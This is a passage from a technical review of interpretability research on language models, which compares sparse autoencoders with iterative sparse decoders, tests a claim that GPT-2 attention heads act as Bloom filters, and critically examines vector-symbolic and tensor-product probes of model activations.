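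They also measured how well each method recovered the features. They paired the recovered features with the true ones, using the best one-to-one matching, and averaged the correlations between the paired values. A score of 1 means perfect recovery apart from scale. A low score can arise by chance. With 100 features, FISTA scored 0.30 on the new combinations using a dictionary of random directions.

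The width sweep covered dictionaries of 50, 100 and 200 features, with 3, 5 or 10 active. FISTA with the true dictionary jumped to a score of nearly 1 once the width passed about 2k ln(n/k), the main term of the sparse-recovery formula in the previous section. For 100 features with 10 active, this is 46 dimensions. SAEs also improved with width but levelled off at scores between 0.2 and 0.5, even at widths where FISTA was almost perfect.

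More data did not help the SAEs much. Barin-Pacela and colleagues varied the training set from 100 to 100,000 examples, using 100 features, 10 of them active, in 47 dimensions. TopK SAEs, which keep only the k largest values, and ReLU SAEs both stalled at about 0.35 to 0.45. JumpReLU SAEs, which zero every value below a learned threshold, got worse, falling from about 0.45 to below 0.1.

A more powerful encoder did not handle new combinations of features either. In a small example with three features and two dimensions, adding a hidden layer made recovery nearly perfect on the two pairs of features seen in training. When the third pair appeared, the SAE still encoded every point using the two training pairs.

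### Why the controls point to the dictionary

Unlike FISTA with the true dictionary, an SAE has to learn its dictionary, and it estimates the feature values with an encoder. Barin-Pacela and colleagues changed one of these differences at a time. They also learned a dictionary without an SAE by alternately running FISTA to estimate the feature values and adjusting the dictionary's directions to reduce the remaining error.

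| Dictionary | Decoder | Recovery score |
|---|---|---|
| true | FISTA | 0.95 or more |
| learned by alternating with FISTA | FISTA | 0.75–0.95, falling to about 0.3 for 10,000 features |
| learned by an SAE | FISTA | about 0.15–0.4 |
| learned by an SAE | the SAE's encoder | about 0.15–0.4 |

FISTA solves the problem at every size tested, up to 10,000 features, when it is given the true dictionary. It loses most of that recovery when given the SAE's dictionary instead, and does only slightly better than the SAE's own encoder with that dictionary. This suggests that the SAE's dictionary limits recovery at test time.

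Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran two further checks on whether FISTA was badly set up. Its penalty λ was 1,000 times the one used to train the SAEs, so they tried values from 0.001 to 2. With 5,000 features, the best setting raised the score from about 0.25 to 0.4 for some SAEs, compared with about 0.95 using the true dictionary. Starting FISTA from the SAE's estimate gave the same answer as starting from zero. The learned directions had the right lengths but pointed the wrong way, and rescaling them made no difference.

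The controls don't test a one-pass encoder with the true dictionary. That combination would probably do badly too, because with 10 active features in 47 dimensions, the typical interference on a simple readout is about 0.27, while the average strength of an active feature is 0.5. The experiment shows that a better decoder can't make up for a bad dictionary, but not that the SAE's encoder would be adequate with a good one.

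For the TopK SAE with 100 features, the encoder seems to be a bigger problem than the dictionary. The dictionary's directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones, and FISTA scored 0.87 with this dictionary on new combinations. But only about half the features that the SAE's own encoder selected were correct.

A weak encoder can also damage the dictionary during training because, as Vafaii and colleagues point out, the estimated feature values determine how training updates the directions. In support of this, the alternating method, which uses FISTA during training, produced much better directions than SAE training did for dictionaries of up to 500 features. On the classification task with new combinations, the alternating method reached an accuracy of 0.92, against 0.83 for a linear probe.

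But with 5,000 features, the alternating method also failed: its directions had an average cosine of only about 0.25 with the true ones. Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that learning dictionaries at scale is the main open problem. However, this experiment had only 5,000 training examples with 10 active features each, so each feature appeared about ten times. With 100 features, the same number of appearances per feature gave a score of only about 0.5, and ten times as many raised it to 0.98. The failure at large sizes may therefore come largely from a lack of data. This is less of a constraint for language models, since researchers can record billions of activation vectors.

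### Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Barin-Pacela and colleagues could not measure how well each method recovered them. Instead, they trained classifiers on each method's feature values, using eight text datasets with labels such as the topic of a news story. The baseline was a linear probe on the raw activations.

For Pythia-70M, which has 512 dimensions at the layer tested, the dictionary had 2,048 columns. The alternating FISTA method reached an average accuracy of 92.38%, compared with 92.21% for both the SAE and the probe. On the larger Gemma-2-2B, with 16,384 columns, FISTA reached 95.79%, the probe 95.62% and a TopK SAE 94.63%. FISTA beat the SAE on all eight datasets and the probe on six.

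The advantage over the SAE on Gemma is consistent, but the advantage over the probe is only 0.17 percentage points on each model. On Pythia, this is about the size of the variation between training runs. The probe's high accuracy means that the labels were already easy to read linearly, which left little room for sparse recovery to improve on it. The datasets also did not hold out any combinations of features, so they did not test the weakness that the synthetic experiments exposed. FISTA was not run on the SAE's dictionary, so it is unclear whether the gain on Gemma came from the dictionary or the decoder.

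### SAEs that take more than one step

Vompa attributes the problem to the encoder. Adding a ReLU to a linear readout does not remove its interference limits, so a standard SAE has them too. Vompa suggests that these limits could explain the failures on new combinations, and cites a proof that transformers can do LISTA-like decoding themselves. If a language model does this, it might use features that it packs too densely for a standard SAE to read.

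Vompa's IHT-SAE refines the output of a TopK SAE by iterative hard thresholding. Each round computes the residual, updates all the feature values with a learned step size and keeps the k largest. The number of rounds can exceed k, so the decoder has several chances to replace a wrongly chosen feature. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) presents MP-SAE, which uses matching pursuit as its encoder and trains the dictionary through all of the encoder's steps. Interference still distorts the inner products used at each step, but matching pursuit needs only the largest one to belong to an active feature.

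Vompa trained these SAEs on the image model CLIP and the language model Qwen3-4B, with 32 active columns per input. The table shows how much of the variance in CLIP's activations each SAE explained, and how much each model's loss rose when the SAE's reconstruction replaced the original activations. Without the replacement, the losses were 1.70 for CLIP and 1.98 for Qwen3-4B.

| Encoder | CLIP variance explained | CLIP loss increase | Qwen3-4B loss increase |
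|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, one pass | 70.0% | 0.056 | 0.100 |
| IHT-SAE, 4 rounds | 75.1% | 0.029 | 0.098 |
| IHT-SAE, 16 rounds | 75.8% | 0.026 | 0.132 |
| MP-SAE, 32 steps | 76.2% | 0.020 | 0.041 |

Iteration clearly helps on CLIP, whichever method is used. On Qwen3-4B, four rounds of hard thresholding make no clear difference and sixteen raise the loss. Matching pursuit cuts the increase in loss by more than half. Vompa attributes this to a few very large feature values in the language model, which matching pursuit removes first so that they don't distort the estimates of smaller ones. All four SAEs explain about 99.9% of the variance on Qwen3-4B, so variance explained is a poor guide to how well a reconstruction preserves what that model uses.

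Better reconstruction does not always mean better features. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested SAEs on large synthetic datasets with known features. They found that matching-pursuit SAEs (MP-SAEs) improved their reconstructions by exploiting noise from superposition, without learning the true features. Costa and colleagues got better results on a small dataset of 20 features arranged in a hierarchy, with general categories and their subtypes. Their MP-SAE recovered the relations both within and between levels, unless the features overlapped strongly, while other SAEs distorted one of the two kinds of relation. They caution that the method may work less well on data without a hierarchy.

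Interpretability scores on GPT-2 Small are inconclusive. O'Neill and colleagues asked a language model to explain 500 features from each method and then use the explanations to predict which texts would activate each feature. The median score was around 0.6 out of 1 for both a standard SAE and an iterative decoder. An encoder with one hidden layer, which still used a single pass, scored 0.83. O'Neill and colleagues think poor tuning probably lowered the iterative decoder's score.

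### A better decoder with a wrong dictionary

A per-input decoder finds the best explanation its dictionary allows. Suppose musicians appeared only in French texts in the earlier example, and training replaced the musician direction with a merged one, proportional to (1, 0.4, 0). FISTA would explain the original text with this single column, and the small error would not reveal that it had missed two separate features. A text that mentions a musician but is not French would give h = (0, 0.4, 0). The best non-negative fit would then use the merged column at a strength of 0.15 and leave 86% of the squared length of h unexplained. More iterations would not improve the fit, because no column points in the right direction.

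The benefit of a better decoder therefore depends on how close the dictionary is to the true one. With 5,000 features and badly wrong dictionary directions, tuning FISTA raised the score only from about 0.25 to 0.4. With 100 features and the TopK dictionary, FISTA reached 0.87, and five rounds of further dictionary learning raised this to 0.94. A random starting dictionary needed about 50 rounds to reach that score. Starting from an imperfect SAE dictionary can thus save many rounds of learning, although Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that this advantage disappeared at 5,000 features.

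Improving the decoder and the dictionary together may be more useful. Vafaii and colleagues do this with BeFOND, which replaces the SAE's encoder with iterative decoding and adjusts its dictionary updates so that it doesn't learn rare features more slowly than common ones. On synthetic data, they found that interactions between overlapping features during decoding mattered more as superposition increased. On Gemma-2-2B, BeFOND with 524,000 columns, trained on about 6 million tokens, matched a published set of SAEs trained on 8 billion tokens at detecting concepts from single features.

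## Attention heads tested as Bloom filters

Balogh (2026), in *The Anxiety of Influence*, proposed that some attention heads in language models work like Bloom filters. This is a hypothesis about what part of the model does, whereas sparse recovery is a decoding method that researchers apply from outside. A Bloom filter's error rate follows a known formula, so researchers can test the proposal against it.

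### The false-positive formula

In the earlier "cat" and "dog" example, each word had two positions in a row of bits. In general, a Bloom filter has b bits and h hash functions, each of which assigns every possible item to one position, as if at random. Inserting an item switches on its h bits, and querying an item returns a match if all h of the item's bits are on.

Inserting s items takes hs switches. Each one misses a given bit with probability 1 − 1/b, so the bit is still off at the end with probability (1 − 1/b)^(hs), or about e^(−hs/b). A false match occurs when all h bits of an absent item are on, which has a probability of about

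p ≈ (1 − e^(−hs/b))^h.

The formula for the false-match rate treats the bits as independent, which is slightly wrong for small filters. Adding hash functions gives each lookup more bits to check but also fills the filter faster. For b bits and s stored items, the best number of hash functions is (b/s) ln 2, which leaves about half the bits on. With 64 bits and 5 stored items, a well-chosen filter makes false matches 0.2% of the time. With 180 items, the lowest false-match rate is 94%, using a single hash function.

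### Attention as a membership query

Attention heads move information between the tokens of a text, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, a head multiplies the activation vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. In the language model GPT-2 small, these are vectors with 64 entries each. The head takes the inner product of the current token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, and divides each result by 8, the square root of 64. A softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the head outputs the weighted sum of the values.

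Checking whether a token has appeared before is a membership query in which the earlier text is the stored set and the current token is the item. A head can detect a repeat if its matrices give each token's query a high inner product with the same token's key. A large attention weight on an earlier position then indicates a match. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which traced how GPT-2 small identifies the indirect object of a sentence, had already found three heads that attend to repeated names and called them duplicate-token heads.

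Balogh searched for such heads in GPT-2 small, medium and large and in Pythia-160M, using 100 sentence triplets. One sentence in each triplet repeated a word, as in "The doctor examined the patient and the doctor prescribed medicine". Another had no repeated content word, and the third replaced the second "doctor" with a synonym, "physician". A head qualified if it met three conditions:

- Its average weight on the first copy of a repeated word was more than three times its weight on a random earlier position when nothing was repeated.
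- It missed fewer than 10% of repeats, where a miss means a weight below 0.01.
- Its average weight on the first copy was above 0.05.

Four of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small qualified: L0H1, L0H5, L1H11 and L3H0 (L0H1 is head 1 in layer 0, the first layer). Their weights on repeated words were 51 to 146 times the baseline, while the next-best head reached 2.7 times. GPT-2 medium had three such heads, GPT-2 large 27 and Pythia-160M four, none of them in late layers. A randomly initialised GPT-2 had none, so training produces them.

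### The fixed-length test and head L3H0

If these heads are Bloom filters, they should make more false matches as the text contains more distinct tokens. Balogh's first test also lengthened the text as it added tokens, so either change could have caused the errors. A second test fixed the length at 200 tokens, made up of s distinct tokens to store, five new tokens as probes, and padding. A probe counted as a false positive if it gave the stored tokens a weight above 0.1. The table adds two calculated columns, one for the formula fitted to L1H11 and one for the best 64-bit filter at each load.

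| Stored tokens (s) | L1H11 | Formula, b = 5, h = 0.86 | L0H1 | L0H5 | Best 64-bit filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62.7% | 62.3% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| 20 | 97.3% | 97.2% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 22% |
| 50 | 100% | 100% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 54% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 3.3% | 0.0% | 79% |
| 180 | 100% | 100% | 4.0% | 0.7% | 94% |

In the first test, L3H0 followed the formula closely, with a fitted size of 59 bits. In the second, L3H0 and three ordinary heads used as controls gave a false positive on every probe, even with five stored tokens. Balogh concluded that L3H0 attends to all earlier text, that its original curve was an artefact of length, and that only three of the four heads test membership.

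The control was a good idea, but this conclusion is doubtful. Balogh ranks L3H0 only 50th among duplicate-token heads, whereas *Interpretability in the Wild* puts it in the top three on repeated random tokens. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) repeated that identification and got L0H1, L0H5 and L3H0. Length doesn't seem to explain the change either. In a further control with 50 distinct tokens, the shortest text had 55 tokens, which leaves room for the probes but no padding. L3H0 still scored 100%, although its original curve gives 69% at that load.

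A more likely explanation is that the test counts attention as a match even when the head has found none. A head's weights must add up to 1, so a head that finds no match still has to put its weight somewhere, often on the first token. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, describe how GPT-2's position embeddings can cause this attention to the first token. In a related analysis, Balogh adds up the weight on all the stored tokens. If the fixed-length test did the same, a head that put its weight on the first token would give a false positive every time, as L3H0 and the control heads did.

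### L1H11 and a curve through two points

For L1H11, Balogh reports a perfect fit (R² = 1.0) with b about 5 and h about 0.86. The arithmetic is right. At s = 5, hs/b is 0.86, so the share of bits that are on is 1 − e^(−0.86) = 0.577. Raising that to the power 0.86 gives 0.623, close to the measured 62.7%.

But the fit is weak evidence for a Bloom filter. It adjusts two parameters to five points, and three of those points are at 100%, which any curve that levels off there will match. Only the other two points determine the two parameters. The curve 1 − 0.9e^(−0.175s), which involves no hash functions, fits them just as well, giving 62.5% and 97.3%. A real filter also needs a whole number of hash functions, and the fitted value is 0.86, although b = 5 and h = 1 come within about a percentage point of both measurements.

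Fixing the length also didn't isolate the number of distinct tokens, because the stored tokens still grow from 2.5% of the text to 90% as s rises from 5 to 180. A head that spread its attention evenly over 200 positions would give the stored tokens a total weight of 0.025 at s = 5, 0.1 at s = 20 and 0.25 at s = 50, so it would cross the 0.1 threshold at about the load where L1H11 saturates. This assumes that the padding came before the probes. If it came after them, the probes could not attend to it, because GPT-2's heads only attend backwards, and the text they could attend to would still have grown with s. A better control would fill the same 180 positions with many copies of a few tokens, since inserting an item twice doesn't fill a Bloom filter any further.

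### Why L0H1 and L0H5 don't fill up

L0H1 and L0H5 have clearly lower error rates than the formula predicts for a 64-bit filter. To match their error rates at 180 tokens, a Bloom filter would need about 1,200 bits for L0H1 and 1,900 for L0H5. Balogh calls them high-capacity filters but does not establish how they work.

The comparison with 64 bits is flawed because an attention head keeps a separate key for every token rather than compressing the whole text into one 64-entry record. For 180 tokens, the keys contain 11,520 numbers, and the head compares the query with each key before it adds anything together. Clarkson and colleagues note that a Bloom filter is a bundle of sparse binary vectors with each entry capped at 1. It fills up because all the items share the same bits. In an attention head, the capacity limits on bundles apply to the output, where the values are summed, but Balogh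 measured the attention weights.

L0H1's weights may explain how it stays accurate. Kamoda and colleagues split the attention scores in GPT-2's first layer into parts that depend on the tokens, their positions or both, without running the model. In L0H1, the token part is highest when the two tokens are identical. The current token always matches itself, and on ordinary text this head mostly attends to the current position. If the current token has not appeared before, the head therefore puts little weight on the earlier text. If it has appeared once before, the two positions match about equally and should each get about half the weight. Balogh's average weights on the earlier copy were 0.48 for L0H1 and 0.45 for L0H5.

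Suppose a token's score with itself exceeds its score with each of s other tokens by a gap g. The softmax then gives the others a total weight of s/(s + e^g). To keep this weight below 0.1, the gap must be about 7.4 for 180 other tokens and 9.7 for 1,800. Kamoda and colleagues found token scores in L0H1 from −47 to 127, or about −6 to 16 after division by 8, so gaps of this size are quite possible. Errors become more likely as the text grows, but increasing the gap by about 2.3 offsets a tenfold increase in tokens.

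The formula was still useful as a test because it gave researchers a reason to measure how errors depend on the number of stored tokens, which the older label, "duplicate-token head", doesn't predict. The nearly flat error rates show that these two heads don't rely on a 64-bit summary of the text.

### Errors that follow similarity of meaning

Ordinary hash functions scatter similar items, so a Bloom filter that stores "doctor" is no more likely to return a false match for "physician" than for "marble". Attention scores are inner products, so they tend to be similar for tokens with similar vectors. Balogh tested this with 100 target words and 1,284 sentences such as "The chapter was noted and the sections was confirmed", where a probe word replaces the second "chapter". The probes ranged from very similar to the target ("sections", cosine similarity 0.9) to fairly similar ("trilogy", 0.5)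 to unrelated ("sulfur", 0.1).

At a cosine of 0.9, the false-positive rate was 37% for L0H5, 58% for L0H1 and 85% for L1H11. L0H5 made no errors once the cosine fell to 0.5. At 0.4, L0H1 made none and L1H11's rate was 1%. That 1% is hard to reconcile with the five-bit filter. About six tokens come before the probe in these sentences, and at that load the fitted formula predicts false positives for 68% of probes, however dissimilar they are to the stored tokens. The two tests probably measured attention differently, one to the target word and the other to all the stored tokens. If so, the five-bit figure reflects the measurement method more than the head.

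Balogh suggests that the heads are distance-sensitive Bloom filters, which test whether an item is close to any member of a set. Kirsch and Mitzenmacher introduced these filters in *Distance-Sensitive Bloom Filters* (2006). The filters use locality-sensitive hash functions instead of ordinary ones, so similar items tend to be sent to the same position. Insertion works as in a standard Bloom filter. A query counts how many of the item's bits are on and returns a match if the count reaches a threshold, which can be less than all of them. *Practical Near Neighbor Search via Group Testing* (2021) defines the goal with two similarity levels. The filter should usually return a match if some stored item's similarity to the query is above the higher level, and rarely if every stored item's similarity is below the lower one. By this standard, a match between "sections" and "chapter" may not be an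 error.

This account fits the pattern of errors but makes the capacity problem worse. In one of Kirsch and Mitzenmacher's examples, the filter stores 1,000 bit strings and has to distinguish strings that differ from a stored one in at most 10% of positions from strings that differ from all of them in at least 40%. Each hash function then needs an array of about 2.1 million bits. For 180 strings, the same formula gives about 131,000 bits. Their filter can also miss near matches, a fault that *Distance Sensitive Bloom Filters Without False Negatives* (2016) addresses.

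Kirsch and Mitzenmacher wanted a quick answer without comparing the query to the entire set, but attention makes that full comparison. A plain similarity search over stored keys, without hashing, explains both the graded errors and the high capacity of L0H1 and L0H5.

### The missing test of the weights

Balogh's evidence is behavioural, and the paper acknowledges that it doesn't include an analysis of the query and key weights. The missing experiment would compute each head's score for every pair of tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257. If the head matches identical tokens, each token should score highest with itself, and high scores between different tokens should predict which pairs of words cause false positives. Supporting a hashing account would also require evidence that the keys sort tokens into a few discrete classes, instead of just placing similar tokens near each other.

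Kamoda and colleagues did part of this for L0H1 by plotting a random sample of tokens. The rest could follow the method used in *Copy Suppression* (2023) for a later head, L10H7. *Copy Suppression* ranked each token's score with itself across the vocabulary and used a baseline to check whether the head merely matched similar vectors. L1H11 would be harder to analyse than the two layer-0 heads because its keys also depend on what layer 0 adds.

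Scores alone don't show what the model uses the heads for, so Balogh also replaced the outputs of all four original candidates with their averages. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by 9.3% on sentences with repeated words and by 13.0% on sentences without them, so the model evidently uses the heads for more than detecting repetition.

A much smaller network gives an example of weight-level evidence for a Bloom filter. *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters* trained a network with one hidden ReLU layer on a vocabulary much larger than the network's width. The network received the sum of a few tokens' vectors and had to give those tokens equal probability. Its input weights fell into two clusters, which assigned each token a fixed set of hidden neurons, like the positions chosen by hash functions. The output weights used the same sets. The hidden layer reduced overlapping contributions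 to roughly on or off. A token that was not in the input got a full share of the probability when the input tokens' sets together covered its own. This network does store several items in one shared vector, as a Bloom filter does. The author says there is no evidence that large language models do the same.

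## Probing language models with vector-symbolic codes

A vector-symbolic code binds items into pairs before bundling the pairs together, so unlike a Bloom filter, it can record which items belong together. Some researchers have trained a separate network to translate a language model's activations into such a code. Others have looked for binding that the model itself performs, and have better causal evidence.

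### Unbinding and clean-up with eight signs

Suppose one vector has to record that Denmark's currency is the krone and Mexico's is the peso. Each country is a role, and its currency is the value. Each of the four words gets a codeword of eight signs (+1 or −1), and these codewords form the codebook. Binding multiplies each country's codeword by its currency's codeword, entry by entry, and bundling adds the two resulting vectors.

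| Vector | Entries |
|---|---|
| Denmark | + + + + − − − − |
| krone | + + − − + + − − |
| Mexico | + − + − + − + − |
| peso | − + + + − + + − |
| Denmark × krone | + + − − − − + + |
| Mexico × peso | − − + − − − + + |
| bundle of the two pairs | 0, 0, 0, −2, −2, −2, 2, 2 |
| bundle × Mexico | 0, 0, 0, 2, −2, 2, 2, −2 |

Multiplying the bundle by Mexico unbinds Mexico's currency. Mexico × Mexico is +1 in every position, so the second pair turns back into peso. The first pair becomes Denmark × krone × Mexico, which acts as noise. In the last row, five entries have peso's signs and the other three are zero.

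Clean-up removes this noise by comparing the result with every codeword in the codebook. The inner products are 10 for peso, 2 for Denmark, and −2 for both krone and Mexico, so clean-up returns the exact codeword for peso. With only eight entries per codeword, success depends on a lucky choice of codewords, but random codewords with thousands of entries work reliably until the bundle reaches its capacity.

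### Factoring a product of unknown parts

Unbinding recovers one part of a pair when the other part is known. If every part is unknown, the decoder has to factor the product, which is much harder. Three attributes with 100 possible values each give a million possible products. The decoder can't tell that a guess with two correct parts and one wrong part is close, because the guess's product looks unrelated to the right one.

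The usual method is a resonator network, which Raviv (2024), in *Linear Codes for Hyperdimensional Computing*, describes. It keeps an estimate of each part, starting with the sum of all the codewords that part could be, and repeats three steps:

1. Multiply the product by the current estimates of all the other parts. If those estimates are right, only the missing part remains.
2. Compare the result with each codeword in the missing part's codebook, and add up the codewords, weighted by similarity.
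3. Keep the signs of this sum as the new estimate.

Resonator networks often work in experiments, but Raviv knows of no proof that they converge.

Raviv avoids the search by using linear codes, in which the product of any two codewords is another codeword. Multiplying a few basis codewords together generates all the others, so seven are enough for a codebook of 128. To factor a product, the decoder only has to find which basis codewords went into it, which means solving a system of linear equations if + counts as 0 and − as 1. For example, if the basis codewords are Denmark, krone and Mexico from the table above, only Mexico is negative at position 2, only krone at position 3 and only Denmark at position 5. The product of all three is + − − + − + + −, and the minus signs at positions 2, 3 and 5 show that it contains all three.

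Raviv's tests used three to five unknown parts, with up to 128 codewords for each. The algebraic method always succeeded, usually in under 0.2 seconds. At width 500, a standard resonator implementation succeeded in 40% of trials with three codebooks of eight codewords, in 10% with four such codebooks, and never in the larger cases.

This comparison puts the resonator at a disadvantage. Raviv counted it as failing if just listing the codewords took ten times longer than the whole algebraic method. The resonator also had to use linear codebooks, which leave very little information in its starting estimates. Those estimates come from summing the codewords, and at any position where the codewords of a linear code differ, exactly half are negative, so the sum is zero. For a random linear codebook of eight codewords, this happens at about seven positions in eight.

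Published results for random codebooks allow a fairer comparison. The task was to recover both parts of every pair in a bundle of width 256, where each part had 110 possible values. Plain resonator networks could do this more than 99% of the time for bundles of one pair, Raviv's method for bundles of five, and an improved heuristic for bundles of eight.

The algebraic method's main weakness is noise. A single flipped sign in the example leaves the equations without a solution, and finding the nearest codeword in a random linear code is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in general. *Efficient Vector Symbolic Architectures from Histogram Recovery* (Deng and Raviv, 2025) therefore uses a more structured code. Each codeword has N blocks, and a polynomial with K coefficients determines which of N symbols goes in each block. The symbols are perpendicular vectors, so a decoder can count how often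 each one occurs in a block of the bundle, then find the polynomials that match these counts. Two different polynomials agree in at most K − 1 blocks, so the decoder can separate up to (N − 1)/(K − 1) distinct codewords.

With N = 64 and K = 4, for example, the code has 4,096 entries and about 17 million codewords, and the decoder can separate any 21 of them. Noise does no harm if it shifts each count by less than one half. If larger noise replaces one symbol in each of five blocks, the decoder can still separate 16 codewords.

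All these guarantees depend on a designed codebook. A language model's feature directions are not sign vectors with a known multiplication rule, so researchers have to translate the activations into such vectors before using this algebra.

### The Hyperdimensional Probe

In *Hyperdimensional Probe*, Bronzini, Nicolini and colleagues (2025) trained such a translator for each of six language models, from GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters) to Llama 4 Scout (109 billion). The models read analogies with the final word missing, such as "Denmark : krone = Mexico :". The word pairs came from 44 domains, including currencies, nationalities and verb forms, and the researchers added arithmetic.

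The codebook gave each of 2,996 words a random codeword of 4,096 signs. The probe then worked as follows:

1. Record the last token's activation vectors from the second half of the model's layers.
2. Group these vectors into five clusters and add up the cluster averages.
3. Pass the sum through an encoder, a neural network with at least 55 million parameters, which outputs 4,096 numbers between −1 and 1.
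4. Unbind the output with a word from the text, such as Mexico, and compare the result with the codebook. A cosine above 0.1 counts as a detection.

During training, the encoder's target for this example was the sign of Denmark × krone + Mexico × peso. On unseen analogies from the same corpus, its output had the right sign at 93% of positions, averaged over the six models, compared with 75% when the activations were shuffled. This baseline is high because the two products sum to zero at about half the positions. If the code turned every zero into −1, as the baseline suggests, an encoder that always output −1 would be right 75% of the time.

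Under the same assumption, unbinding a perfect encoder's output with Mexico would give a vector whose cosine with peso is 0.5. Its cosine with an unrelated codeword would typically be about 0.016 in absolute value. An unrelated codeword is therefore very unlikely to exceed 0.1 by chance, and clean-up should be reliable if the encoder is.

For the main test, Bronzini and colleagues changed the wording to "Denmark is to krone as Mexico is to". The table shows how often each method found the missing word. Results are averaged over the six models, except for the two controls, which used Llama 3.1 8B. The "logit lens" method applies the model's output layer to intermediate activations to see which words score highest.

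| Method | Missing word found |
|---|---|
| Model's own top prediction | 35% |
| Logit lens | 54% |
| SAE, ten most active columns | 46% |
| SAE, 100 most active columns | 82% |
| Hyperdimensional Probe | 83% |
| Control: probe with shuffled activations | 8% |
| Control: probe with unrelated words | 10% |

The probe's score ranged from 69% for GPT-2 medium to 89% for Llama 3.1 8B. It found nothing in 12% of cases, but in about 90% of arithmetic cases in the two models that the researchers broke down by subject. The gap between the probe and a model's own answers was largest for Llama 4. The probe found the right word in 87% of cases, while the model put it first in only 8%, mostly because it predicted a space.

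A second experiment used questions about short passages and a code that bundled each question's main words without binding them. The encoder was much less accurate in this experiment, with an average cosine of 0.53 to its target for Llama 3.1, compared with 0.24 for shuffled activations. After Llama answered, the words the probe found were 4.8% less similar to the question than before it answered, and 8.0% less similar when the answer was wrong. Bronzini and colleagues suggest that the model loses focus on the question when it makes mistakes. The correlation between answer quality and the share of question words found was only 0.2, so the evidence for this is weak.

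### What the probe's success shows

The researchers chose the code and trained the encoder to fit it. Another binding operation would probably have worked too, as long as the encoder could learn it. At most, the scores show that the activations contain information about the words, not that the model stores this information by multiplying codewords.

Even the claim about information is uncertain, because the test used the same word pairs as the training data. An encoder that recognised Mexico in the activations could output Mexico × peso because it had learned that pair in training, even if the language model had not retrieved "peso". The controls don't rule this out, since a memorised lookup would also fail with shuffled activations or unrelated words. In about 2% of cases, the probe returned a word paired with the right key in a different domain, such as a country's capital instead of its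 language. Bronzini and colleagues treat these as signs of memorisation, but a memorised pair from the right domain would count as a success.

This also makes the Llama 4 result hard to interpret. The model may have represented the answer without outputting it, or the encoder may have supplied it. Training another encoder on wrong pairs, such as Mexico with krone, could help distinguish these possibilities. If it learned those pairs equally well, the pairing would be coming from the encoder. Testing on pairs that never appeared in training would also help.

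One weakness of the comparisons is that the researchers tried several words for unbinding and chose the best by checking the results against the context words and the correct answer. This probably made little difference, since the obvious choice, the first word of the incomplete pair, was best in 80% of cases. A more serious weakness is that they didn't compare against an ordinary probe trained to predict the missing word from the same activations. The SAEs were trained without the answers, so their lower scores may reflect the lack of supervision rather than any advantage of vector-symbolic codes.

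The probe also translates in only one direction, so it can't test whether the model uses the information the probe finds. In a preliminary experiment, Bronzini and colleagues added a decoder and used it to switch the language of generated text, with accuracy from 20% to 96% depending on the languages. This shows that vectors from the decoder can influence a model, but the intervention swapped one language vector for another and did not involve binding.

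### Fillers and roles

Tensor-product representations are an older way to bind a value, called a filler, to a role. The binding is a table of every entry of the filler vector multiplied by every entry of the role vector. If the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (0, 1), the table for "the actor will see the chef" has the actor vector in its first column and the chef vector in its second. Swapping the nouns gives a different table. Unbinding recovers each filler exactly if the role vectors are linearly independent. However, the table is larger than either vector, while multiplying entry by entry keeps the width the same.

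Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, tested whether codes of this form, mapped linearly to a network's width, fit its activations. They specified the roles and learned the vectors and the map. For small recurrent networks that copied or reversed six-number sequences, the fit explained 94% of the variance, and replacing the real hidden state with the fitted one preserved the output 99.97% of the time. For simple subject-verb-object sentences, the fit explained over 90% of the variance in three models built to produce sentence embeddings, and over 60% in Qwen3-8B, OLMo-2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B.

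Zhang and McCoy also used the fitted formula to calculate weights for linear probes and SAEs, without training these separately, and both performed about as well as the usual versions. They then used the formula for activation patching, in which researchers replace an activation with one from another input and observe how the output changes. They calculated the difference between the two subjects from the formula instead of running the model on both sentences. The effects had correlations of at least 0.9998 with those of ordinary patching.

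These results are good evidence that the activations are sums of parts that can be changed separately, but weaker evidence that words and roles are combined by multiplication. The sentences used 82 different words, and the fits for patching had filler vectors of 128 entries and role vectors of four, which is enough to give every combination of word and role its own arbitrary direction. The fit would then be an ordinary sum of features, such as "the subject is the actor", with no shared structure between "actor" as subject and "actor" as object.

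Combinations missing from the training data are a better test, because a list of separate features can't predict them. In an exploratory experiment, Zhang and McCoy found that their fits generalised to such combinations. This is evidence for shared structure, but the experiment tested how accurate the fits were, not whether the model uses that structure.

### How language models tie entities to attributes

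Other researchers have changed a model's activations to learn how it tracks which attribute belongs to which entity. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) traces this work to Feng and Steinhardt, who found that models attach "binding ID" vectors to entities and their attributes. In "The cup is blue and the bowl is green", one ID links cup with blue and another links bowl with green. Later researchers found directions that encode the order of the pairs. Changing an activation along these directions made the model pair an entity with a different attribute.

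Order is not the only signal. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, designed pairs of texts that separate three possible ways of retrieving an answer. In the first text, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the second, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Ann. The researchers copied the last token's activation from the second text into the first. The new answer depends on what that activation carries:

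- the position of the fact, here second, gives "jam";
- the name in the question, Ann, gives "ale";
- a direct pointer to the answer gives "pie".

They found a mixture of all three across nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. In lists of 20 facts, position dominated at the beginning and end but accounted for only about 20% of the behaviour in the middle. Many of the remaining answers came from facts near the right position.

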